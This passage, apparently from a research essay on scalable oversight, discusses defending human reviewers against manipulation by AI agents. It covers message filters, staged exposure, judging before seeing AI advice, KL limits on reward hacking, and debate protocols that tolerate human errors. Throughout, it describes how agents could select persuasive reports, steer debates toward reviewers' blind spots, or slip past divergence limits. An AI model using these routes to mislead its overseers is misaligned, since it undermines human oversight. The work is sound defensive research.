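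Suppose the AI's estimate is 5 out of 10, and an essay adds 2 points to whatever score the reviewer would otherwise have given. The AI accounts for this and predicts a score of 7. If the reviewer gives a 7, the estimate stays at 5. An 8 raises it and a 6 lowers it, but the attacker cannot predict which will happen.

Correcting for an input's effects afterwards protects the AI's decision more than it protects the reviewer. If an essay makes the reviewer give a 10 regardless of the facts, the AI will ignore the score, but it will also lose the reviewer's help. The reviewer may also be left with changed values. These are good reasons to block the essay before the reviewer reads it.

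Christiano listed several complications. Nobody has defined the ideal deliberation that produces X. An AI that defers to people does more than treat their judgement as evidence, and one that subtracts 2 points from a reviewer's score is in effect overruling the reviewer. An attacker may also know things about other people's views that the defender doesn't.

### When the filter does not know what is normal

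Christiano also considered an attacker that thinks of several things a person might plausibly say and sends the one most likely to push the reader towards a chosen conclusion. Each message could have come from an honest person, but the effects add up. Christiano expected a defender to notice after a few messages that they all push in the same direction.

For example, suppose the attacker thinks of ten natural messages each time and sends the most persuasive. The chance that at least one of the ten is among the most persuasive 10% of natural messages is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An honest sender's message is in that group 10% of the time. The attacker is therefore about 6.5 times as likely as an honest sender to send such a message, and about 276 times as likely to send three in a row.

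The filter must also account for how rare attackers are. If one sender in 1,000 is an attacker, three such messages raise the probability of an attack to only about 22%, and five raise it to about 92%. An attacker could delay detection by selecting only an occasional message, but would then have less influence.

The calculation assumes that the filter knows how persuasive natural messages are. Dai worries that it may not, especially in philosophy, where neither the reader nor their AI may be able to detect a false claim. Christiano argued that a defender may be able to tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but cannot see the other messages the attacker considered. The defender therefore can't tell whether someone is selecting messages or whether honest reasoning leads to the message's conclusion. He thought this problem would arise only when the right answer depends on things that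 other people know but the reader and their AI do not.

Half the messages from an honest person with a good new argument might fall in what the filter considers the most persuasive tenth. An attacker who picked the most persuasive of ten such messages would nearly always send one in that range, so three in a row would favour manipulation by only about 8 to 1. A filter that still expected only 10% of honest messages to fall in that range would calculate 276 to 1. The honest person would send three in a row one time in eight, and the filter might then block them for making a good argument.

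A company has an advantage over someone reading messages from strangers, because it can run its research agents many times and see what they usually write. But if training has already taught an agent to be persuasive, its usual reports will be persuasive too. The company could compare them with reports from a version of the agent not trained on the reviewer's approval. Any difference might be due to selection for persuasiveness, or only to the trained agent doing better research.

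Dai also worried that such filters could hinder people who want to change their minds. Suppose Dai reached an unexpected moral conclusion and wanted to discuss it with Christiano. Dai's own AI might warn that sending the message would make Christiano's AI more suspicious and increase the risk of being blocked. People's moral progress would then depend more on what the filters expected and let through than on people's own thinking. A poor filter could also be hard to replace, because anyone who proposed a better one might look like an attacker.

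Christiano replied that he had pictured filters protecting people as they went about ordinary business during a short, dangerous period. People could leave difficult moral questions until afterwards, and meanwhile tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He was less sure that people would stop arguing about morality during that period or that communities could trust one another again afterwards, and the first doubt concerned him more.

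A safety reviewer has less freedom to wait. If an agent argues in a report that deleting a test model would wrong the model, and the company plans to delete it next week, the reviewer needs to judge the argument before then. The reviewer also depends on the agents for much of what they know about the experiments, and Christiano thought a filter would have the most trouble telling selection from honest reasoning in that situation.

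## Introducing new inputs in stages

Besides filtering individual inputs, a company can control the order and pace at which a reviewer sees new kinds of input. *Staged exposure* means widening the range of inputs gradually and checking the overseer's judgement before each step. Rohin Shah described the aim for an idealised overseer as having experiences only when ready for them. That imagined overseer can spend years getting ready, but a company needs a test of readiness that a working reviewer can take between reports.

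Suppose the company sorts possible inputs into sets S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, each containing the previous set plus some less familiar material. The reviewer starts with S₁, moves to the next set only after passing a check on the current one, and goes back a set after failing. Unlike screening, which tests the input, staged exposure tests the reviewer, so an essay that is off limits in January may be allowed in June. Waiting alone would not count as staged exposure, because it would neither prepare the reviewer nor check whether they were ready.

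The method assumes that someone who judges well at one stage will probably judge well at the next. This is plausible if exposure harms judgement gradually, for example by slowly shifting a reviewer's standard. The assumption is doubtful for the kind of argument that worries Wei Dai, which might change someone's aims on first reading. A check on S₃ would then reveal little about S₄, unless weaker versions of the argument had already appeared in S₃.

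No published experiment has tested a complete schedule for introducing new inputs in stages to people who oversee AI. The existing evidence covers parts of such a schedule, within a single judgement, over months of work, and across successive rounds of training.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

At the smallest scale, inputs can be staged within a single decision. The reviewer looks at the evidence, records a verdict and a level of confidence, and only then sees what the AI concluded. The reviewer can then compare the AI's answer with their own, and the company can see how much it changed their judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study of pathologists, found that final estimates fell on average about halfway between the expert's own assessment and the AI's advice, whether the advice was better or worse. Under time pressure, the advice influenced them more.

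*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) directly tested the order of human judgement and AI advice with 240 trainee teachers in China. The trainees read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their choices, a second saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. One was based on the inference that a quiet pupil was not engaged, although the pupil took notes and finished the work.

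| Recommendation | Correct when judging first | Correct when seeing AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who judged first also copied the misleading answer in full less often, in 26% of cases against 47%. The small difference under good advice could easily be due to chance. If we take the figures at face value, judging first helps on balance whenever more than about 6% of recommendations are misleading. But the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of roughly 12 points under good advice, and with a loss that large, judging first would help on balance only if more than 40% of recommendations were misleading.

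The two procedures also differed in more than order, since only the first group had to answer unaided. The groups showed no clear difference when tested without AI about two weeks later, so the procedure may protect the judgement at hand without improving people's ability to judge.

### When a first judgement is not enough

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on scalable oversight in which all participants recorded a view before consulting the AI. Many still ended up trusting wrong answers.

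In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one on each of contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 freely, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of each person's four. Half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer.

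Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, and the planned analysis found no reliable difference in how much the two groups improved. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments did help when the model was wrong. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer. Someone who began undecided would typically end up 74% confident in that answer after reading the arguments, compared with 83% without them. Telling participants about a possible bonus made no detectable difference.

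Participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. They would have fewer contradictions to find if the model were consistently wrong or good at deception.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they recorded a probability, read an answer by GPT-4 that they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and updated it. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before updating their probability a final time. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its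 answer.

The list did not improve accuracy. People who had it got 73% right and people without it got 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse. That difference disappeared in a second wave of 39, who earned $15 for nearly every correct answer and had somewhat different instructions. Subject experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction.

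Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI, and took this as support for its answer. A safety reviewer could make the same mistake by checking ten claims in a report, finding them all true, and trusting a conclusion that depends on an eleventh.

Ten further people did the research without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right, about the same as the 106 people in the main experiment. Two of the ten did better than all 106, and two did worse than nearly all of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that working without an AI answer is as good, but the result is a reason to have at least one reviewer form a complete judgement without seeing the AI's conclusion.

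These experiments seem to conflict with Yan's, but neither had a group that skipped the first answer, so they do not measure how much recording it helped. Their participants also had much less basis for a first answer. They began at 55% on questions where guessing gives 50%, while Yan's trainees, working without AI in a follow-up test, scored 41–47% on questions where guessing would give about 6%. A plausible explanation is that judging first protects people who know enough to form an opinion but does little for those who are nearly guessing. A safety reviewer may know enough to judge a familiar honesty test but be nearly guessing about a concept that an agent recently invented.

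Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the specialised exam questions, conversations that led to a correct answer were shorter. This suggests that people often relied on their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy adds nothing once the model knows everything the person knows. The pattern did not appear on the story questions. In a shorter 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results cover only simple methods and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They also think the bias might be weaker among expert judges.

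### Keeping the two judgements independent

The reviewer's first judgement must also stay hidden from the AI. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's opinion first. Others judged first and then pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average and those who judged first scored 82%. This difference was not reliable, though the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

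The AI's opinion was less independent when the doctor went first. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. The comparison therefore did not separate the effect of the doctor judging first from the effect of the doctor's diagnoses on the AI.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, found similar behaviour in newer models. They gave 61 difficult hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models. When a simulated doctor's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. A reviewer who sees their own mistake repeated in an AI's supposedly independent analysis may become more confident in that mistake.

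Agreement between two independent judgements can also mislead. In the last of three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their own. Overall they did about as well as when the verdict was visible from the start, but they did worse when the AI was wrong. In about a quarter of those cases they had made the same error as the AI, so there was no disagreement to prompt a second look. A company that sends only disagreements for a second review would miss the errors its reviewer and its agents share, so it should also re-examine some cases where they agree.

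Requiring a first judgement is one of several *cognitive forcing* methods, which interrupt people before they accept an AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews evidence that, in one-off decisions, such methods reduce overreliance more dependably than explanations do. It also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three of the methods failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It reports no known test of the methods against manipulation in longer conversations with AI.

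### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic science has the closest established practice to introducing inputs in stages. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the scene to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. After seeing Mayfield's prints, the examiners began to find features in the unclear crime-scene print that were not there. *Biased and Biasing* describes how the FBI laboratory then put more emphasis on a linear approach.

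*Linear sequential unmasking* formalises this approach. An examiner first analyses the trace from the scene without seeing the suspect's sample, and records their findings and how confident they are in them. They then see the suspect's sample. They may still revise the first analysis, but only within limits, which let them correct mistakes while reducing the sample's influence on how they interpret the trace.

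*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends the approach to expert decisions in general, because people can reach different conclusions when they see the same information in a different order. Under LSU-E, experts examine the evidence itself before any other information, then move from the more objective and less biasing information to the rest. For example, a detective would watch a camera recording before reading what a witness remembers.

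A reviewer of AI-written research could follow the same order. They would first examine the test code and raw results and write down what they conclude from them. They would then read the agent's description of the method, its conclusion, and finally its argument for releasing the model. After each step, they would record any change to their assessment and the reason for it. The comparison with forensics is imperfect because, unlike a fingerprint, an agent that learns from the reviewer's approval can learn to make even raw results look persuasive.

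### Practice and feedback

A company can spend months preparing reviewers for manipulation by letting them practise on weak or known examples. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people who had rebutted weak attacks on a belief would resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. Researchers now use this idea, called *inoculation*, against misinformation. In the online game *Bad News*, for instance, players learn common tactics by spreading false stories.

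In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021), people played either *Bad News* or Tetris and then rated headlines. *Bad News* players rated misleading headlines as less reliable than Tetris players did. Among 151 people who took further tests at regular intervals, the effect lasted at least three months. In a second experiment, 194 people took no tests in between, and the effect was no longer detectable after two months. The repeated tests may have worked as practice.

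*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Written and video lessons on resisting misinformation could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped prolong its effect. A single training day for new reviewers would therefore probably not be enough.

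Inoculation might also make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on two such games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones (a shift in criterion), but no better at telling true headlines from false ones (no change in d′). A later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, covering 33 inoculation experiments of various kinds, found better discrimination without a general rise in suspicion. The results may differ partly because the kinds of lesson differed. A company can test which effect occurs in its own reviewers by including sound reports in the practice material and counting false alarms.

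Feedback can keep a reviewer's criterion for reporting a flaw steady when real flaws are rare. Wolfe and colleagues had found that people miss more hidden objects when few images contain one. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), they tried several remedies that failed, then found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. People then kept a better criterion through long periods with few targets and no feedback. A reviewer could spend part of each week on a batch of reports with many known flaws. This might not help with flaws the reviewer can't recognise even when looking straight at them.

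A warning may also reduce how much of a faulty AI's bias people keep, even when it does little to stop them following the bad advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people judged whether patterns contained more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. While the advice was available, people made errors on that type 32% of the time with a warning and 35% without. In a second phase, which tested whether they had taken on the AI's bias, the error rates were 15% with a warning and 24% without, compared with 6% for people who had never had AI advice.

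These experiments used headlines, images and coloured cells. An AI writing a research report is more likely to manipulate reviewers with a selective statistic or a test that cannot detect scheming. Practice material should therefore come from the company's own agents, including reports that fooled earlier reviewers.

### Searching for attacks, rotation and rest

Christiano's proposed search for attacks could also strengthen overseers. *Red teams*, whose job is to find weaknesses by attacking, could mix their attacks in with the ordinary questions from which the AI learns. If they found an attack that worked on a careful overseer, Christiano thought the overseer could probably be strengthened against it.

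A company could show a reviewer a mild version of a successful attack, explain how it worked, and later test whether the reviewer recognises a stronger version. This method prepares reviewers only for attacks that the red team can find and recognise as attacks. Keeping a collection of successful attacks is also dangerous, because agents could learn from it if it entered their training data.

Rotation and rest address other causes of degraded judgement. A break may cure fatigue, and regular work without AI should help to preserve skill. Moving reviewers between subjects limits how long each is exposed to one agent's arguments. But a reviewer who leaves after three months takes away experience that might have revealed a pattern developing slowly across many reports. Staggering reviewers' terms would help, so that one stays on while another arrives. These suggestions are based on how the harms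 seem to work, and none of the experiments above tested rotation.

### Limiting change between training rounds

A company also controls how unfamiliar its agents' outputs become. Each round of training changes what the agents write, so a large change can take the reviewer well beyond the reports on which they last showed good judgement. Developers often limit the change with a measure called *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

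KL = the average of ln(P_new / P_old) over the new model's outputs

Here P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to the same output. If the two models behave identically, the KL is 0. KL is measured in *nats*. A KL of 1 nat means the new model's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as likely under the new model as under the old.

*Best-of-n* selection gives a simple case. The old model writes n drafts and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Give each possible draft a rank u between 0 (the worst) and 1 (the best), so that all ranks are equally likely for a single draft. Picking the best of n makes a draft of rank u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n drafts, the average of ln u is −1/n, so

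KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper limit. The true figure can be lower when a model has only a few possible outputs, because several drafts may be identical.

Suppose again that one draft in 1,000 is manipulative, and that the reward model always prefers it to an honest one:

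| Drafts to choose from | KL (nats) | Chosen reports that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 23% |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | 98% |

Choosing the best of 16 reports can make any kind of report at most 16 times as common. So if a reviewer examines 1,000 random reports from the old model and finds none of a certain kind, the company can be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the old model's reports are of that kind, and that fewer than 4.8% of the reports in the next round will be. This applies only to kinds of report that the reviewer can recognise.

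The limit also has to be combined with new judgements from the reviewer. The last three rows of the table correspond to one, two and three rounds of choosing the best of 16, if each new model learns to imitate the chosen reports perfectly and the reward model stays the same. Each round is a modest step, but after three rounds nearly every report is manipulative. If the reviewer judged a large sample after the first round and spotted the manipulative reports, the company could correct the reward model before the second round.

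### What a divergence limit leaves open

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when nobody collects new judgements. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimised outputs for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in the stand-in's score followed

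R(d) = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL, and α and β are numbers that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. A company that knew these numbers could stop there, but estimating them requires judgements it can trust. The stand-in never changed, so the experiment shows why developers need new judgements but not what happens if the person who supplies them also gets worse.

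A KL limit is weaker than the best-of-n example suggests. Choosing the best of 16 drafts can raise the share of manipulative reports from 0.1% to 1.6% at most. Another training method could in principle raise it to about 36% within the same 1.84 nats, because KL is an average and allows a huge increase in one rare kind of output if the rest hardly change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model occasionally makes extreme errors, a new model can get very high reward with a small KL while being no more useful than the old one.

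*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposes limiting the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in rare behaviour more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the example above, a chi-squared limit set at the level that best-of-16 reaches would hold the share of manipulative reports to about 9% instead of 36%. This method prevented the exploitation of faulty rewards better than a KL limit in several test settings, including training on human feedback.

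These measures all compare the new model with the old one and do not account for the reviewer. A report can be likely under the old model and still be new to this reviewer, and changing one number can make a familiar report false without making it look unusual. Divergence limits slow the change in what a reviewer sees, but the company still has to check how the reviewer responds.

Collecting new human judgements in frequent rounds is practical, at least for ordinary ratings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its models and reward models about weekly with fresh human feedback. Checking the raters before each update would make this a form of staged exposure.

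### An illustrative schedule for the safety reviewer

The following schedule combines these parts for the reviewer of AI-written safety research. It is an untested illustration, and its numbers are meant to show the trade-offs.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | Control reports with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports by people and older agents on familiar honesty tests | Colleagues plant errors in old reports |
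| 2 | Reports by the new agents on the same tests | An agent plants errors on instruction |
| 3 | Reports that use concepts the agents invented, without their arguments for release | Agents study small models that developers deliberately made deceptive |
| 4 | Complete reports, with the agents' arguments | A red team trains an agent to write misleading reports |

The reviewer always records a verdict on the raw results before reading the agent's conclusion. The company mixes *control reports*, whose flaws it already knows, into the ordinary work so that the reviewer can't single them out for extra care. It allows the agents one limited round of training between checks.

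At each check, the reviewer judges 50 flawed and 50 sound control reports, and advances to the next stage if they miss no more than 8 flaws and wrongly flag no more than 8 sound reports. A reviewer who still errs on 10% of each kind, like the one in the earlier example, passes about 89% of the time. If their rate of missed flaws has doubled to 20%, they still pass about 29% of the time. With 100 reports of each kind and a limit of 15 errors on each, the pass rates become 92% and 12%.

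A reviewer whose judgement hasn't changed still fails the smaller check about one time in nine by chance, so after a first failure the reviewer rests and takes a second check with new reports. After a second failure, they return to the previous stage. Another reviewer then re-examines every verdict they gave since the last check they passed, and the company discards any model it trained on those verdicts. Otherwise, the reviewer's mistakes might still affect the agents after the reviewer has recovered.

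To test whether exposure is affecting a reviewer's judgement, a second reviewer judges the same control reports but never reads the new agents' work. If the first reviewer's detections fall from 45 to 38 while the second's stay at 45, exposure is a likely cause. If both fall, the control reports may have become harder. The second reviewer can also check the first one's reasons for a change of view without reading the essays that prompted it. Once the second reviewer reads a disputed report in full, the company needs a new unexposed reviewer.

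### What can defeat the schedule

A reviewer's judgement can drift gradually without failing any check. Suppose the reviewer's rate of missed flaws rises by 2 percentage points at each check. A company that compares each result only with the previous one will see nothing unusual, but after five checks the rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. Comparing every result with the first one helps, as does keeping some of the original control reports in every later check. The judgement of the people who set the checks can drift too, particularly if they read the same agents' work. They might come to regard a planted flaw as harmless and remove it, so the unexposed overseer should have a say in any change to the control reports.

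A harder problem is that control reports can contain only known kinds of flaw, and nobody knows the correct answers for the most advanced work. The small deceptive models in stage 3 provide known answers, but a capable model might hide its aims in ways that small models can't. A red team can train an agent to mislead, but it can label the agent's reports correctly only if it knows where they are wrong. A reviewer who passes at stage 4 can still handle known kinds of deception, but the company has to assume that this skill extends to unknown kinds. It could delay irreversible decisions until later evidence confirms or contradicts the reviewer's judgements, but for some failures that evidence would appear only after release.

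The schedule also takes time that a competitor may not spend. At an hour per report, a baseline test and three checks would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and the larger version would take twenty weeks. Managers who see a rival about to release a model will be tempted to use the smaller check, then to count a near miss as a pass, then to let the reviewer skip a stage. Time pressure also makes the remaining judgements worse if reviewers respond as the pathologists did, by relying more on the AI's answer. A company can make these shortcuts harder to take by fixing the thresholds before it knows the results and giving someone outside the product team the power to enforce them, but a competitor that runs no checks will still have an advantage.

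## Oversight that tolerates some wrong judgements

A reviewer who passes every check will still get some questions wrong, and the company may never learn which. Developers could design oversight so that its conclusions hold despite a limited number of these errors, instead of trying to prevent every one. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a version of this for debate in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. His proposal is a mathematical sketch, and the case for it is theoretical.

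### Errors in unknown places

Irving treats the human overseer as an *oracle*, H, which takes a question and returns an answer. People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so H can return different answers, each with some probability. A *verifier*, M, puts many questions to H and combines the answers into a verdict. To decide whether a new model is safe, M might keep splitting the question into parts until it reached questions the overseer could answer directly, then ask the overseer every one. This would take far too long, so debate tries to reach the same verdict by following a single path through the questions.

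A shortcut is no better than the procedure it shortens. If the reviewer errs at random, M can ask more questions and average out the mistakes. If the reviewer is always wrong about a certain subject, M has to reach its verdict by way of other questions. Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of M. He therefore looks for rules that make debate safe under a modest assumption about people, which he calls claim G:

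H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ.

The claim does not specify where the errors are. If a company knows that its reviewers misread a certain kind of graph, it can deal with that separately. G covers the mistakes nobody has found. With a million equally likely questions and an ε of 0.1%, the reviewer could be wrong every time about 1,000 of them.

### Letting the critic overwrite answers

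In Irving's version of debate, an AI called Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and another called Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a *classifier*, R, which accepts or rejects each possible question. Whenever the reviewer receives a rejected question during the debate, Bob can replace the reviewer's answer with any answer he likes. R may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

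Suppose Alice argues that a dangerous model is safe by relying on the 1,000 questions that the reviewer gets wrong. Bob can reject exactly those questions and supply the right answers, so her argument fails as it would in front of a perfect judge. Neither the reviewer nor the company needs to know which answers were wrong.

Bob can also replace correct answers with false ones, so an honest Alice needs an argument that still holds whichever answers he changes. If both players have unlimited computing power, Irving expects an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) in which Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to errors on a fraction ε of questions.

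This protects against false claims but also rejects some true ones. Suppose 9,000 of the million questions bear on whether an honesty test works, and Alice wins if most of the answers to them favour the test. If the reviewer gives 6,000 favourable answers, Bob can overwrite 1,000 of them and Alice still has a majority. But if only 99 questions bear on the test, Bob can overwrite them all, and Alice loses however good the test is. The reviewer's own mistakes make it even harder for Alice to win. If they are on questions Bob doesn't change, up to 2,000 of the million answers may be wrong.

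### A snapshot in place of a classifier

Real AI systems have limited computing power. Irving notes that players with this limit can take account only of sets of errors that have an efficient description. For example, Bob could reject every question that contains a certain kind of graph. If the reviewer's mistakes are scattered across 1,000 questions with nothing obvious in common, Bob may be unable to specify them, even though they fall within his allowance. Irving suspected that some useful guarantee would remain, but he was not confident.

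Even with an easily described set of errors, R must give a decision on every possible question, and writing out all these decisions would take far too much space. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead:

1. The debate starts with a question, such as whether the new model is safe.
2. The developers take a snapshot of Bob and call it Cliff. Cliff can say whether to reject any question.
3. They show Cliff random questions from μ, to check that he does not reject too many.
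4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever Cliff rejects a question for the reviewer, Bob decides the answer.

Cliff returns to the same saved state after each question, so he cannot adapt his decisions to how the debate is going. The check in step 3 takes few resources because it needs no human answers. If ε is 0.1%, Cliff should reject no more than about ten questions in a sample of 10,000.

The weakness is that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, possibly including which questions reviewers get wrong about a concept Alice has not yet introduced. Irving wondered whether developers could build Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but did not see how. Different branches of an argument can lead to the same question, so developers cannot simply give each branch its own share of the rejections.

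### Which questions count

Claim G means little without a specified μ. Irving distinguishes a *natural distribution*, such as the questions people normally receive, from the *induced distribution*, the questions that trained debaters ask people.

A reviewer who errs on 1,000 of a million natural questions has an ε of 0.1%. But training rewards Alice for winning, so she may learn to steer every debate towards those 1,000 questions. Every answer the reviewer gives in those debates would then be wrong, even though the reviewer's ability and ε on natural questions haven't changed.

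Bob's power to overwrite answers doesn't remove the problem. If the company sets his limit using natural questions, he can reject all 1,000 answers. This prevents Alice from winning with a false claim, but also with a true claim if her argument depends on the same questions. If the company sets the limit using the questions that come up in debates, Bob can change only one answer in 1,000 while all of them are wrong, so Alice can win with false claims. The second arrangement is safe only if people are also reliable on the debaters' questions, and a good record on ordinary questions does not establish that. Developers can learn the distribution of debate questions by observing what trained debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of natural questions.

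Reviewers' error rate can depend heavily on which questions they judge. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people's error rate was more than twice as high on questions where the assistant's direct answer was wrong as it was across all questions. A debater that learned to favour such questions would raise reviewers' error rate without making them worse at judging any given question.

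In a related discussion with Wei Dai, Irving hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those people usually get right. Dai worried that important questions, especially philosophical ones, would fall outside the range where people are reliable. Dai compared relying on human judgement for those questions to building an AI that answers every physics question with Newton's laws, which could be disastrous if the AI had adversaries.

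Irving replied that physicists can know the energies and sizes at which they have tested a theory without knowing what will replace it. Similarly, a debate might establish that human judgement cannot settle a question. This would limit what people could use AI for, and Irving accepted that the limit would be tolerable only if success did not depend on answering such questions. A reviewer would be better off knowing that nobody can judge a question than being confidently wrong about it, but the company would still have to decide whether to release the model.

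### Dai's objections to the error limit

Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Dai asked how anyone could verify ε on questions with no known answers.

Irving offered two partial solutions. One is to check a sample of questions more carefully, for example by giving a larger team of experts more time, and to see how often the ordinary answers differ from theirs. This requires knowing μ, which he considered hard. It also takes a lot of work when ε is small. For a company to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, the experts would have to check about 3,000 questions and find no mistakes. The experts will also miss mistakes in any blind spot they share with the reviewers.

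The other solution is to choose the largest ε at which debate stays competitive. Developers would raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the highest error rate at which debate is still useful, which may be lower than the rate at which people make errors. If developers settle on 0.1% and reviewers are wrong on 1% of questions, the guarantee no longer applies, and the procedure would not reveal this. Real error rates may be much higher than either figure, as they were on the difficult items that Shi and colleagues selected.

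Dai's other objection was that few arguments might survive Bob's changes. Dai compared debate to the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop running, which no single method can solve for every program. Suppose an oracle that always knows the answer replaces the human, Alice and Bob debate whether a certain program stops, and μ covers all programs equally. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to the one being debated, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

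Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply did not address it. The analogy is an extreme form of the case in which only 99 questions are relevant to the honesty test, and it applies to any claim that depends on a narrow set of questions. It also assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the main question, as he does in the snapshot procedure. If he had to choose beforehand, he couldn't aim his changes at one claim, but he would also find it harder to correct mistakes that affect that claim.

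Another commenter thought a single error rate was too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. This is especially important when overseers keep meeting new inputs. If a company measured ε in January and its reviewers then read persuasive reports until June, the January figure could be too low by then, even if the mix of questions had stayed the same.

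### Arguments that do not depend on one answer

Later work on debate gives a more precise version of Dai's question about which arguments survive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater splits a question so that neither side can find the flaw. For example, Alice might claim that a huge number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that none contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that she is wrong somewhere, but neither can work out where.

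In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice still divides the claim, but Bob only has to estimate the probability that each part is true. Alice picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate then continues with that part, and a human judges only the last part. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw in her argument is, she can't reliably say where Bob's estimates are wrong, so she gains little from hiding the flaw.

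An honest Alice needs an argument that is *stable*. Suppose that each supporting answer has a probability of at most δ of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability that these errors change the conclusion is never more than

ρ × δ

Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most studies of a drug support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, errors must affect at least one-sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. ρ is therefore 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of a wrong conclusion. An argument that needs all 99 of its steps to be right has a ρ of 99.

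Errors can still build up over several levels. If ρ is 4 at each of three levels, the bound on the error rate for the whole argument is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times the error rate at the bottom. If the bottom error rate is 0.1%, the overall rate is at most 6.4%, but if it is 2%, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

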